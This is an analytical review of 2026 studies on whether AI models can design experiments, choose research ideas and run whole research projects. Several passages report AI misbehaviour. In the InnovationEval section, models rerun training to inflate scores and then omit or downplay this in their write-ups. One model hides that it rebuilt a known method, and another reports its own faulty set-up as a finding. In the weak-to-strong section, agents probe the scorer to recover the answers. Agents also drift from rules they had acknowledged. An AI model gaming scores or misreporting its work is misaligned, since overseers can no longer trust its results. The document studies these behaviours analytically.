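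The models responded sensibly by building a test of their own in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden data looked like and collected public datasets to match, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, which was often a poor guide to the real score. Choosing a good measure is also a research skill, and Opus 5.0, the newer model, appears to have more of it. But the two models lost similar proportions, so there is no sign that Opus 5.0 depends less on a clear score.

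### Predicting results before running the experiment

A researcher who knows how an experiment will turn out doesn't have to run it. Good taste probably includes this ability to predict results, which a separate part of the study measured directly. The models read descriptions of 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks, along with the earlier experiments and scores from the same run, and predicted the next score.

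The error is the size of a prediction's miss divided by the average change in score from one experiment to the next earlier in the run. If earlier scores had changed by 0.10 on average and a prediction missed by 0.04, the error was 0.4. Predicting that the next score would equal the last one gave an average error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gave 0.561. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors because of random variation in training. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each and estimated this unavoidable error at 0.211 or more.

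The best models have closed about half of the gap between 0.608 and 0.211. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of it by about October 2030. That is slow compared with a multiplier that doubles every three months. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can choose well among five ideas by ranking them roughly, without knowing their scores. The prediction test also has no human results, and the experts may be no better at it. But models still have to use computing time to find out many things, and better predictions could save some of that time.

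### Where the skill came from

According to the Transformer article on Reed's argument, designing experiments is one of the skills that take real-world experience to learn. Models can now beat specialists at designing small experiments with a clear score, on problems new to both. How the models learned to do this matters for the rest of his argument, but TasteVal can't show this, because outsiders don't know what the companies trained their models on.

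Much of this ability must have come from published research. If most strong answers are new combinations of published methods, a model that has read the literature starts with nearly all the parts. It doesn't know what the papers left out about which parts work well together, but it can often find out within a couple of hours by asking the Coder to try them. Checking was much slower and more expensive for the laser builders Collins studied.

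Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that companies may not yet be training models directly for experimental taste, in which case the improvement is a by-product of general progress. Some evidence for this comes from political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics, each with a question and a method for answering it. Human and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading figure in the field, without knowing which were which. The graders preferred GPT-4's study designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but they judged the designs of almost all the leading models released since January 2026 to be better than his.

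Nobody carried out the proposed studies, so the grades reflect what graders find convincing and are weaker evidence than measured results. The timing is still suggestive, because models became much better at designing studies in political science at about the same time as in AI research, and AI companies have less reason to build special training for political science.

If general progress produced the skill, Reed's premise that AI needs practice at each particular task looks too strong, at least for this kind of work. If the companies instead trained models on hundreds of similar small research problems, the result is consistent with his premise, but also with Davidson's reply that a company can create the practice itself. Either way, a lack of recorded human experience did not keep models below expert level at such work for long.

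This kind of work is favourable, however, because scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and is fairly accurate. TasteVal therefore comes close to meeting the conditions that Kahneman and Klein thought necessary for reliable intuition. Jaffe and Sherburn rated their tasks on METR's 16-factor messiness scale, averaging 7.5, compared with about 3.7 for a set of METR's own tasks. But they acknowledge that the factors missing from their tasks, such as an unclear goal and the need to coordinate with others, are among the most important in leading AI research.

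The size of the experiments is a more serious limit, since small tests can mislead researchers about larger models, as they did with optimizers. In the published example, the trained model has about 33.5 million parameters, and an AI company would use a model of that size only as a stand-in for one thousands of times larger. The final score comes from that same small model, so a researcher gets no credit for predicting which gains will shrink at a larger scale. The models' lead over the experts is therefore in getting results from small experiments. It may be larger or smaller at judging which of those results will hold up in a large one.

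TasteVal also gives every Researcher its problem, so it doesn't test how well they choose problems. In the political science test, graders often thought the models' questions were less valuable than Snyder's, even when they preferred the models' designs. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models were asked which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for human researchers. If models are improving more slowly at choosing problems than at designing experiments, the three-month doubling time exaggerates how fast their research taste as a whole is improving.

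## Choosing which ideas and questions to pursue

Researchers can test an idea by running an experiment, but they seldom learn how the ideas they turned down would have worked. This makes the skill of choosing ideas hard to learn and hard to test, because a test needs a right answer to compare each choice with. Tests have compared choices with measured results, the preferences of experienced researchers, and what a field went on to do. The same model can do well by one of these standards and poorly by another.

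### Predicting which of two ideas will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested a model's predictions against measured results. (This is a different Wen from the one who compared optimizers.) They gave the model two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its safety rules, and asked which would win on more benchmarks. The pairs came from conference papers that reported results for both methods. In each test pair, at least one method had appeared after June 2024, when the training data of their main model, GPT-4.1, ended.

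The leading models of the time did no better than guessing, even with a tool for searching earlier papers. After training on 6,000 older pairs, GPT-4.1 with the search tool was right on 77% of the 1,585 test pairs. Twenty-five researchers also judged 45 pairs about language processing, with five voting on each pair. The majority vote was right on 48.9% of these pairs, and the AI system was right on 64.4%. The human score rose to only 60% when the best researcher on each topic was picked after the fact.

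Two-thirds of these experts had published on their assigned topic, so long experience had apparently not made them good at this task. One possible reason, based on Kahneman and Klein's conditions, is that researchers get little feedback on ideas they only read about. But the gap between 64.4% and 48.9% is only seven answers, and the experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, much less than they would spend choosing their own project.

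The team also tested the system on 33 pairs, each comparing an unpublished idea with an existing method. It was right on 21 (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this is only weak evidence that the skill extends beyond published work.

Measured results can be used to determine which of two methods worked better, but not whether the goal was worth pursuing. Pairs of methods taken from published papers also exclude most failures, which a researcher has to be able to recognize when choosing a project.

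Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) found in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that a small model can learn the same task. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. It scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%.

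The small model's lead disappeared outside language processing. On subjects such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties, the small model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. The main test ideas also came from the same years as the training ideas, so the task was closer to filling gaps in a known record than to forecasting. When the team trained another version to explain its choices, it began giving superficial reasons, such as that one idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

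Leading models can now predict, with some accuracy and without special training, how a proposed change will affect a machine-learning program's score. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* They collected 288 proposed changes to programs for eight old machine-learning contests. Five models read the code, its current score and the proposed change, then predicted the new score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether the score would rise or fall, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in results. Under simple statistical assumptions, running the idea it ranked highest would yield about 70% of the gain from the best idea.

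The 82% probably overstates how well it would choose in practice. The researchers had asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, whereas in real research every candidate is supposed to help. Performance also varied between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for 94% of the variation on classifying toxic comments, but only 39% on identifying dog breeds. Bansal and colleagues wanted to measure what a model brings to an unfamiliar task, but they cite another team's finding that records of past experiments improve such predictions, so experience with a particular problem still seems to help.

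In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) measured at Meta how much an AI agent benefits from better choices about what to run. The agent had 24 hours on one chip for each of 20 machine-learning tasks. At every step it wrote 15 candidate programs, and a copy of the same model picked one to run. With this help, the agent needed about 15 hours to reach the score it otherwise reached in 24.

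The team then estimated the value of near-perfect choices by running all 15 candidates at each step and keeping the best, without counting the extra time. This raised the average score from 0.684 to 0.748, on a scale where 1 matches the best published result. Choosing by reasoning alone captured about 40% of that gain. Choosing after small pilot experiments captured about 70%, even though the pilots used part of the 24 hours. A model can therefore partly compensate for imperfect taste by running small tests, where such tests are possible.

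### Letting the model choose the question

In all these tests, someone else had set the goal. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) left more of the choice to the models. Kanke gave six models seven papers on language processing, all from August and September 2026 so that the models would have little follow-up work to copy. Working either alone or as a team of copies, each model proposed five small experiments inspired by a paper. It stated in advance what result it was looking for in each experiment and how likely that result was, then ranked the five by how worthwhile they were to pursue.

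Another model then tried to run all 415 proposed experiments, including those ranked last, with up to 45 minutes on one chip for each. It got results from 412. This makes the study especially useful, because researchers rarely learn what the rejected options would have shown. Three AI models acting as auditors judged whether each experiment was sound and valuable. Two of the same models had searched the literature beforehand to see whether the experiment was new.

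The models rated 194 of the 415 experiments as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that AI reviewers considered non-obvious. About two-thirds of all the experiments built on the original paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5% began work in a direction that the paper had only suggested. The four larger models made eight attempts in total at one paper, on a faster way of generating text, and all eight began with the same check of an argument in the appendix.

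GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced two-thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way. They also set stricter tests, and got the result they were looking for in 25% of their sound experiments, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A low success rate can therefore come from setting stricter tests. In one case, four proposals tested much the same hypothesis, and the reviewers read all four results as supporting it. Three counted as successes because they had required a difference of 5 percentage points, but the fourth had required 8 and counted as a failure.

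The models were less good at choosing among their own proposals. Their first choice matched the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But always taking the experiment the model wrote first did about as well. The ranking's advantage was 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15. The models tended to write down the obvious experiments first and then rank them in roughly that order.

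Their forecasts beat a simple base rate, but a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five descriptions did about as well. The original had also searched the literature and, when it worked alone, could read the paper's code, but this made no measurable difference.

All the labels came from AI models, and two of the three auditors were among the models being tested. Kanke found that the auditors tended to rank obvious follow-ups higher, so they may have undervalued the unusual choices that people often associate with good taste. He had no human researchers for comparison, and humans might also do no better than taking their first idea. The models knew that every experiment would run, which gave them little reason to rank carefully.

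Ranking ideas poorly costs little at this scale. When a model worked alone, proposing and running five experiments cost about $15 on average, so it could run all five. A company can't test every idea when each test needs a month on a large cluster.

### Comparing proposals with what a field did next

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared research ideas from AI models with those of whole research communities. The team gave AI agents the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them, and measured how closely these resembled the papers people published between January and August 2026. Because good papers in the same field often have little in common, the team used the 2026 papers' resemblance to one another as the human level. The proposals reached about 26% of that level in the literature they cited and 18% in their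 ideas.

The agents covered a field's general directions better than its concrete approaches. In one comparison, proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash covered nearly all the tasks and nearly all the methods that people worked on, but only about half of the task-method combinations that people had used.

Some language models contain many specialized parts, called experts, and fetching them from slower memory takes time. A 2026 paper addressed this by training the model to reuse experts it had used recently. An AI proposal for the same problem was to leave the model unchanged, try to predict which experts it would need, and fetch them early. This might work well, but it counts as a miss because it differs from the paper's approach.

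The gap between directions and approaches exists partly because approaches are more specific and so harder for anyone to match. The 2026 papers in machine learning systems shared a problem with another paper about 28% of the time, but an approach only 4% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell further behind these human rates on approaches than on problems. Llama 4 Scout matched roughly a third as often as the human papers on both, so its results don't show a particular weakness in approaches.

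At least in this comparison, whether an idea matched what the field did next was a poor guide to its quality. Of the six models tested, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but expert reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched few, and the reviewers scored its proposals above the human papers for soundness, presentation and contribution.

The expert reviews are better evidence of a real weakness. Eleven reviewers scored a sample of 192 proposals and papers without being told which were which. They gave the AI proposals 50 out of 100 for expected success and the papers 71, though presentation scores differed by only about 4 points. Proposals that matched no human paper scored lowest, at 47. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these were mostly weaker ideas rather than opportunities people had overlooked.

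This is plausible, though the comparison favours the papers. Their ideas had usually been tested in experiments before publication, while nobody had tried the proposals. The reviewers also identified the AI proposals as AI-written 86% of the time, which may have affected the scores they gave. The six models were mostly small or cheap, and none was a leading model such as Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. The 18% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the best systems choose ideas.

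Citations are another measure of a paper's later popularity. One early test asked models to predict which of 38 papers on training language models by reinforcement learning would gather citations fastest, and the leading models of late 2025 did poorly. A model could have good research taste and still fail this test, because citations depend only partly on how useful other researchers find a paper. They also depend on how many people work on the subject and how well known the paper's authors are.

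### What experienced researchers prefer

The remaining standard is expert preference. Baig and colleagues used it in TASTE, the test of AI safety proposals on which Fable 5 scored 60% and people scored an estimated 77%. The human score depends heavily on how the team selected the comparisons. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated 135 AI-written proposals. When they worked independently, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance.

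The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. For judgements in which a researcher was still strongly confident, agreement with others who had not taken part in the discussion was 68%. The team also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs in the test, with an estimated agreement of 77%. In a summary of the study, Baig and colleagues report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

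In 17% of the early disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. More often, the researchers differed over how well a technique would work (23%) or how to weigh importance against novelty and the chance of success (21%). An experiment could in principle settle how well a technique works but not how much novelty should count, so some pairs may have no single right answer for a model to learn.

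Fable 5 was also weak mainly on pairs whose proposals answered the same question. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs. Both the researchers and the models had instructions not to reward a proposal for answering the question closely. The models often did so anyway, and they did better on same-question pairs when the question was hidden. More thinking also raised Fable 5's overall score, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest.

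These results show whether a model could stand in for experienced colleagues when a researcher wants feedback, but not whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research, because nobody carried them out. Kanke describes an earlier case in which expert reviewers rated AI-written ideas as more novel than human ones, but the advantage disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas.

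### Good choices that would score badly

Each standard can penalize a good choice or reward a poor one. The table gives likely examples.

| Test | What counts as right | Good choice that could score badly | Poor choice that could score well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Winning on more benchmarks | A method that only pays off at larger scale | The better of two pointless methods |
| Kanke | AI auditors' ratings after the experiment | An unusual experiment they undervalue | An obvious follow-up with a clear result |
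| Zhong and colleagues | Resembling papers published soon afterwards | A sound idea that nobody pursued | A fashionable idea that leads nowhere |
| Baig and colleagues | Experienced researchers' preferences | An idea whose value they don't yet see | A convincing proposal that would fail |

None of these studies lets both people and leading models choose their own questions and then measures the results. Kanke suggests a similar test, in which an agent would divide a fixed research budget among its own proposals and could change the division after the first results. Human researchers would get the same budget. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence that models choose questions worse than people do is suggestive but fairly weak, because it relies on expert opinion about proposals that were never carried out, or on models well behind the best.

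### Why feedback on questions is slow and rare

Anyone learning to choose research ideas faces the same difficulty. Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, points out that testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets feedback on her taste only a few times a year. She may have tens or hundreds of ideas for every one she tries, and if that one goes fairly well, she still doesn't know whether another would have gone better.

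Experiments give much faster feedback. Half of the experiments in Kanke's study took 12 minutes or less to implement. By contrast, researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each of the unpublished ideas that Wen and colleagues used, even though those ideas were about prompting language models, which is among the quicker kinds of AI research. At that rate, carrying out one new idea for each of the 6,000 training pairs would have taken one person about 300 years. The team didn't have to do this work because they could collect the pairs from research that other people had already published.

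Researchers may not know whether a question was a good one even after they finish the project. That depends partly on what other researchers build on the result and whether the result still matters when models are larger, and both may take years to become clear.

Olah suggests ways to get quicker but less reliable feedback. A researcher can ask a mentor, as Nanda also advises, or watch what happens when someone else tries an idea she had. But mentors can be wrong, especially about unusual ideas. Olah quotes the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who said that most of his errors came from listening to his mentors' criticisms, and that most of his best work was on ideas that everyone had at first called useless or uninteresting. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since people whose unpopular ideas failed are less likely to talk about them.

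An AI company can also run many projects at once, which produces more feedback but doesn't make it arrive sooner. If it takes six months to find out whether a research direction was worthwhile, a thousand parallel projects would provide a thousand lessons after six months. But the models would have chosen all thousand directions without those lessons, and could apply the lessons only when choosing the next round of projects.

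## Inventing a method and completing a research project

A researcher running a whole project has to decide how to divide time and money, when to abandon an idea, and whether the result is good enough. Tests of a single skill leave out most of these decisions. Two 2026 studies tested AI agents, models that use tools and work through many steps by themselves, on whole projects. The task in one study was to invent a new training method, and in the other it was to write a paper good enough for a leading conference.

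### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether a model can invent a machine-learning method as good as one that people recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results. The published method to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which helps a language model learn from its mistakes.

Suppose a model writes a program that crashes when it receives an empty list. Ordinary reinforcement learning may use only the fact that the attempt failed, which gives little guidance about which of several hundred words to change. In SDPO, the model also reads the error message. This changes its prediction for each word of the program, and it may now favour a check for empty lists near the start. Training moves the model's ordinary predictions towards the ones it made with the message. The same model is both teacher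 and student, and the teacher differs only in having seen the feedback. *Test-Time Self-Distillation*, a paper that applies SDPO to very hard problems, calls this learning signal "dense" because the model gets guidance at every word instead of a single result at the end.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times as many as a TasteVal run. They had no internet access and had to think of ideas, write the code, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

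Neither came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method, but it also slowed training considerably. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains that broke the spirit of the task, 15% remained. Even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods Sol had access to. The full report, Owen (2026), also titled *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, puts Fable 5 at 2%, effectively no improvement.

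Both models' write-ups made the work look better than it was. When progress stalled, the models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If a useless method's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better than the method's true average. The transcripts show that both models knew the reruns would inflate their results. Fable 5 described the aim as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both also described their methods in great detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. A company using such agents would have to check every result, which would offset some of the time they save.

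Epoch AI chose SDPO after it had succeeded, so the standard is high. Many human projects with the same aim presumably find nothing as good. No human team attempted the task with the same budget, so nobody knows how often one would reach even 15%.

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. For them, the task was to reproduce a known method, which doesn't test invention. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, but didn't mention this in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and stopped after several experiments had negative results. Fable 5 also fell short of the published result when Epoch AI gave it the paper.

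These failures resemble the experience of Collins's laser builders, who needed more than a published description. Fable 5.1 apparently knew the details of a working method but took its own failed attempts as a reason to drop it. So part of the difficulty is carrying an idea through, and a model with excellent ideas might still fail there.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, chose projects that, unlike SDPO, had no score. They took a central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an agent. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the human researchers without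 seeing what they found.

One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's internal numbers. The other was how to build an alarm that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as patient records, has become less accurate. The alarm has to work without access to the right answers, and it must stay silent when changes in the data are harmless.

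The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.8 running on OpenClaw, software that lets a model use tools, start helper agents and work for days. Each had $3,000 for model use, separate credits for GPUs, and full internet access. They had five days, later extended to six. The agents could send drafts to several AI reviewers and check their remaining time and money at any moment.

The authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personality 2 out of 6 and the one on alarms 1 out of 6. They thought the data and experiments were poorly chosen and the writing was almost impossible to understand. The agent working on alarms had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

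The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing GPU machines and searched the literature, and a person had to fix only one bug, in OpenClaw itself. Of the eleven coauthors who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents also started well, with hypotheses that both reviewers said were similar to their own early ideas. Their problems began when those ideas produced bad results.

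### How the projects went wrong

Five failures recur in the agents' logs: the agents misjudged how good the work had to be, responded uncreatively to criticism, didn't turn back from dead ends, had poor awareness of resources, and gradually drifted away from instructions.

The personality agent planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three approaches. It tried the first, saw some basic positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours. The alarm agent considered six approaches and discarded them all within fourteen hours. Both agents based these decisions on small or artificial datasets. They started with their most ambitious ideas, so they discarded those first and ended up with the weakest.

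A researcher who relies on a quick test can easily discard a good idea. Suppose one of six ideas works, but a small experiment would detect this only 30% of the time. An agent that tries each idea once has a 70% chance of discarding the good one. If it tries each idea three times independently and discards only those that fail every time, the chance falls to about 34% (0.7³). A larger dataset could lower it further. Experienced researchers learn to ask whether an experiment could have detected an effect before concluding that there is none. The agents had plenty of time to run bigger tests.

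The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, noticed that each time the agent gave up a hypothesis, it moved on to a narrower and duller one. The AI reviews listed fatal problems alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave both kinds similar weight. Both agents also gave too much weight to one lenient outside reviewer's recommendation to accept an early draft.

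Neither agent started over. The alarm agent had more than 100 hours left when it ran out of approaches, but it spent them building a case that the alarm was impossible. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they had demanded a paper and given the agent no way to report failure. Even so, a human researcher might have tried something else while there was still time.

The agents also left much of their budget for running the model unspent. The personality agent used just over a third, and the alarm agent about 40%. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, soon after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. As the days passed, the agents also stopped following rules they had acknowledged at the start. They ignored the time set aside for exploration, only one used the paid review it had been given, and both exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, which alone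 would have led the conference to reject the papers without review.

These agents did better than those in InnovationEval in one respect. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper more convincing, and the agents dropped attractive claims that the evidence contradicted. Opus 4.8 may be more honest than Fable 5 and Sol in such situations. But the agents in InnovationEval were also trying to raise a score, and repeating runs was an easy way to do it.

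### How much weight two papers can bear

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge several possible sources of bias. Some of the core team are known for arguing that self-improvement is unlikely to lead to runaway superintelligence soon, and they chose the questions, built the set-up and interpreted the logs. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The team tried to counter these biases by recruiting coauthors who disagreed with them and by publishing the reviews and as many of the logs as they could.

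The agents also had fewer resources than the human authors, who spent months on their papers and used far more GPU time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this changed the verdicts, because each agent had to answer only one question from a longer paper and left much of its budget unused. Their argument is reasonable about money but weaker about time, because a person who spends months on a question has weeks to notice that the first approach was wrong. Nobody tested whether an expert could write an acceptable paper in six days.

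To check whether OpenClaw had caused the mistakes, the team repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex, OpenAI's own software for running agents. A loop sent Sol back to work whenever it stopped early. Sol still made nearly all the same mistakes, although it found a real dataset to test on, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied mostly on artificial ones. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses. It began testing its best candidate at a larger scale only after most of the money was gone, and it had just a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper.

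### Research with a score

The results look very different when an agent can measure its progress. In April 2026, a team at Anthropic gave agents an open research problem called weak-to-strong supervision: training a strong model with answers from a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored each method as follows:

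gap recovered = (strong model's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (strong model's score when trained on correct answers − weak teacher's score)

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% after training on correct answers, a method that brings the strong model to 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The researchers had expected some of the copies' successful approaches to fail.

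The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' ability. They worked for 800 hours in total and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score, which let them work out the correct answers to the examples they were least sure of. None of the researchers had predicted this or the other tricks the agents found. To see which methods really worked, the team tried two of them on mathematics and coding problems. The best method worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics. When the team then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The team suspects it used the method badly, but the result also fits earlier evidence that gains on small models can shrink at a larger scale.

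People also supplied some of the research taste. The agents made much faster progress when people gave each one a different starting direction, even a vague one. Without these directions, all nine soon converged on a few familiar approaches. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suggest that diversity may matter more than taste. This is plausible when a training run takes less than two hours and the score shows which approach worked best. The agents in the shadow evaluations started with more ideas than they needed but had no reliable way to tell which one deserved more time.

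A larger comparison comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants train a small, 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed level of performance in as few training steps as possible. For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect ran 18 models on the contest 153 times, for up to eight days each on eight chips, without internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. Opus 5 closed 54% and Opus 4.8 closed 39%.

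Almost all the models found the same promising ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. The differences came from how they ran and interpreted their experiments. Weaker models dropped a whole family of ideas after one run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique this way. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retried failed ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that hurt results individually but helped together. One idea it retried late in its run saved 31 steps.

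The agents in the shadow evaluations failed to backtrack like this. Part of the difference must be the model, since those agents used Opus 4.8, which closed less than half as much of the gap as Fable 5. But a score also makes backtracking much easier. An agent can see that an old idea now saves 31 steps, whereas the agent in the alarm project had no sign that an idea it had discarded on the first day was worth another look.

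Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 because, they say, Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Those limits may help explain its 2% score in InnovationEval, but its lead shows that they didn't stop it from doing a difficult optimization project well. Models of this kind also save people time on scored work. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people used either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to help them speed up a training program. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight.

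### Small gains and new mechanisms

The agents in the speedrun did extremely well at improving a score by adjusting and combining known techniques. This is different from finding a new mechanism such as SDPO, which they had little need to do. Similarly, neither models nor experts invented a component in TasteVal.

How much this limits self-improvement depends on where progress comes from. Kapoor and Narayanan, who took part in the shadow evaluations, expect scored research to bring fast progress on narrow goals such as efficiency, but not a broad or explosive loop of self-improvement (*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, 2026). Efficiency is a problem for their argument, though, because a software intelligence explosion is supposed to begin with models that are cheaper to run.

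The history of algorithms gives their view better support. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two big changes produced most of the efficiency gained by 2023, and that the many smaller ones added little. If future progress is similar, agents that are very good at small changes could run out of them fairly quickly and then have to wait for a person to find the next big one. But agents could also test many more small changes than people ever did, and some may matter more at scale.

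### Work from a real research organisation

Most jobs at a research organisation fall between a speedrun and an open question. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its staff's work, including designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. Each model had one attempt per task and roughly the information a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

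That doesn't mean they could do 65% of the job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that a supervisor would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work, and that the requirements the models met may have been the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few words to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone with more experience of such experiments would probably have suspected the set-up first.

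Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's scale of general ability. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. The problems in the shadow evaluations therefore continued after Opus 4.8 in the newest models, though the tasks and the standard were different.

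### Missing experience, rewards for finishing, or a poor set-up

Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about what went wrong. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into an early conclusion. Either problem could have several causes, some of which would be much easier to fix than others.

Missing experience is the explanation that fits Reed's argument. The agents had learned enough from the literature to propose what experts had proposed, but published papers seldom describe a team abandoning its work and starting again. Agents also can't learn from them how long things take. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models don't learn from human writing how much they can do in an hour. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon, so it stops far too soon if it judges a draft finished when a human would. If this is right, records of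 people doing research would supply only part of the missing experience, because agents also need experience of working as agents.

Experience helps only if a model can learn from it. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI study in which leading models played a complicated board game 30 times, kept notes on what they had learned, and did not improve. The newest models play much better, and Epoch AI reports that average scores since GPT-6 Astra have been above the median human's. But these models could be playing better from the first game onwards, so higher averages don't prove that models now improve with practice.

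A second possible cause is training that rewards finishing. A model that learns mostly from tasks where it must hand in an answer may come to treat a complete, well-formatted paper as success. This would explain why the agents kept polishing papers that their own reviewer had rejected, and perhaps why those in InnovationEval described failures as discoveries. It also fits a note Kirgis and colleagues found on another benchmark's leaderboard, according to which people had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. However, the loop in the Codex experiment kept Sol working until its money ran out, and the paper was still poor, so stopping too soon is at most part of the problem. Outsiders also can't see how the companies reward their models, so this explanation rests on behaviour that a lack of experience could produce too.

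The set-up does affect results. A fault in OpenClaw made the alarm agent lose its working memory 14 times and the personality agent five times, although the personality agent's paper was hardly better than the alarm agent's. In the speedrun, Kimi K3 closed 52% of the gap with one set of tools and 46% with another, a small difference compared with the range between models, from 7% to 82%. At Anthropic, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of research steps than when they could choose their own, because the sequence pushed them into full experiments before they had done a quick check of the premise.

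Still, a bad set-up can't easily explain why similar failures occur across different set-ups. Most of the same failures appeared with both OpenClaw and Codex. *InnovatorBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) found impatience and poor resource management in older models using another set of tools. Kirgis and colleagues also asked Fable 5 to redesign their set-up to prevent the failures they had seen. It made sweeping changes based on a single run, which was one of the mistakes it was supposed to fix.

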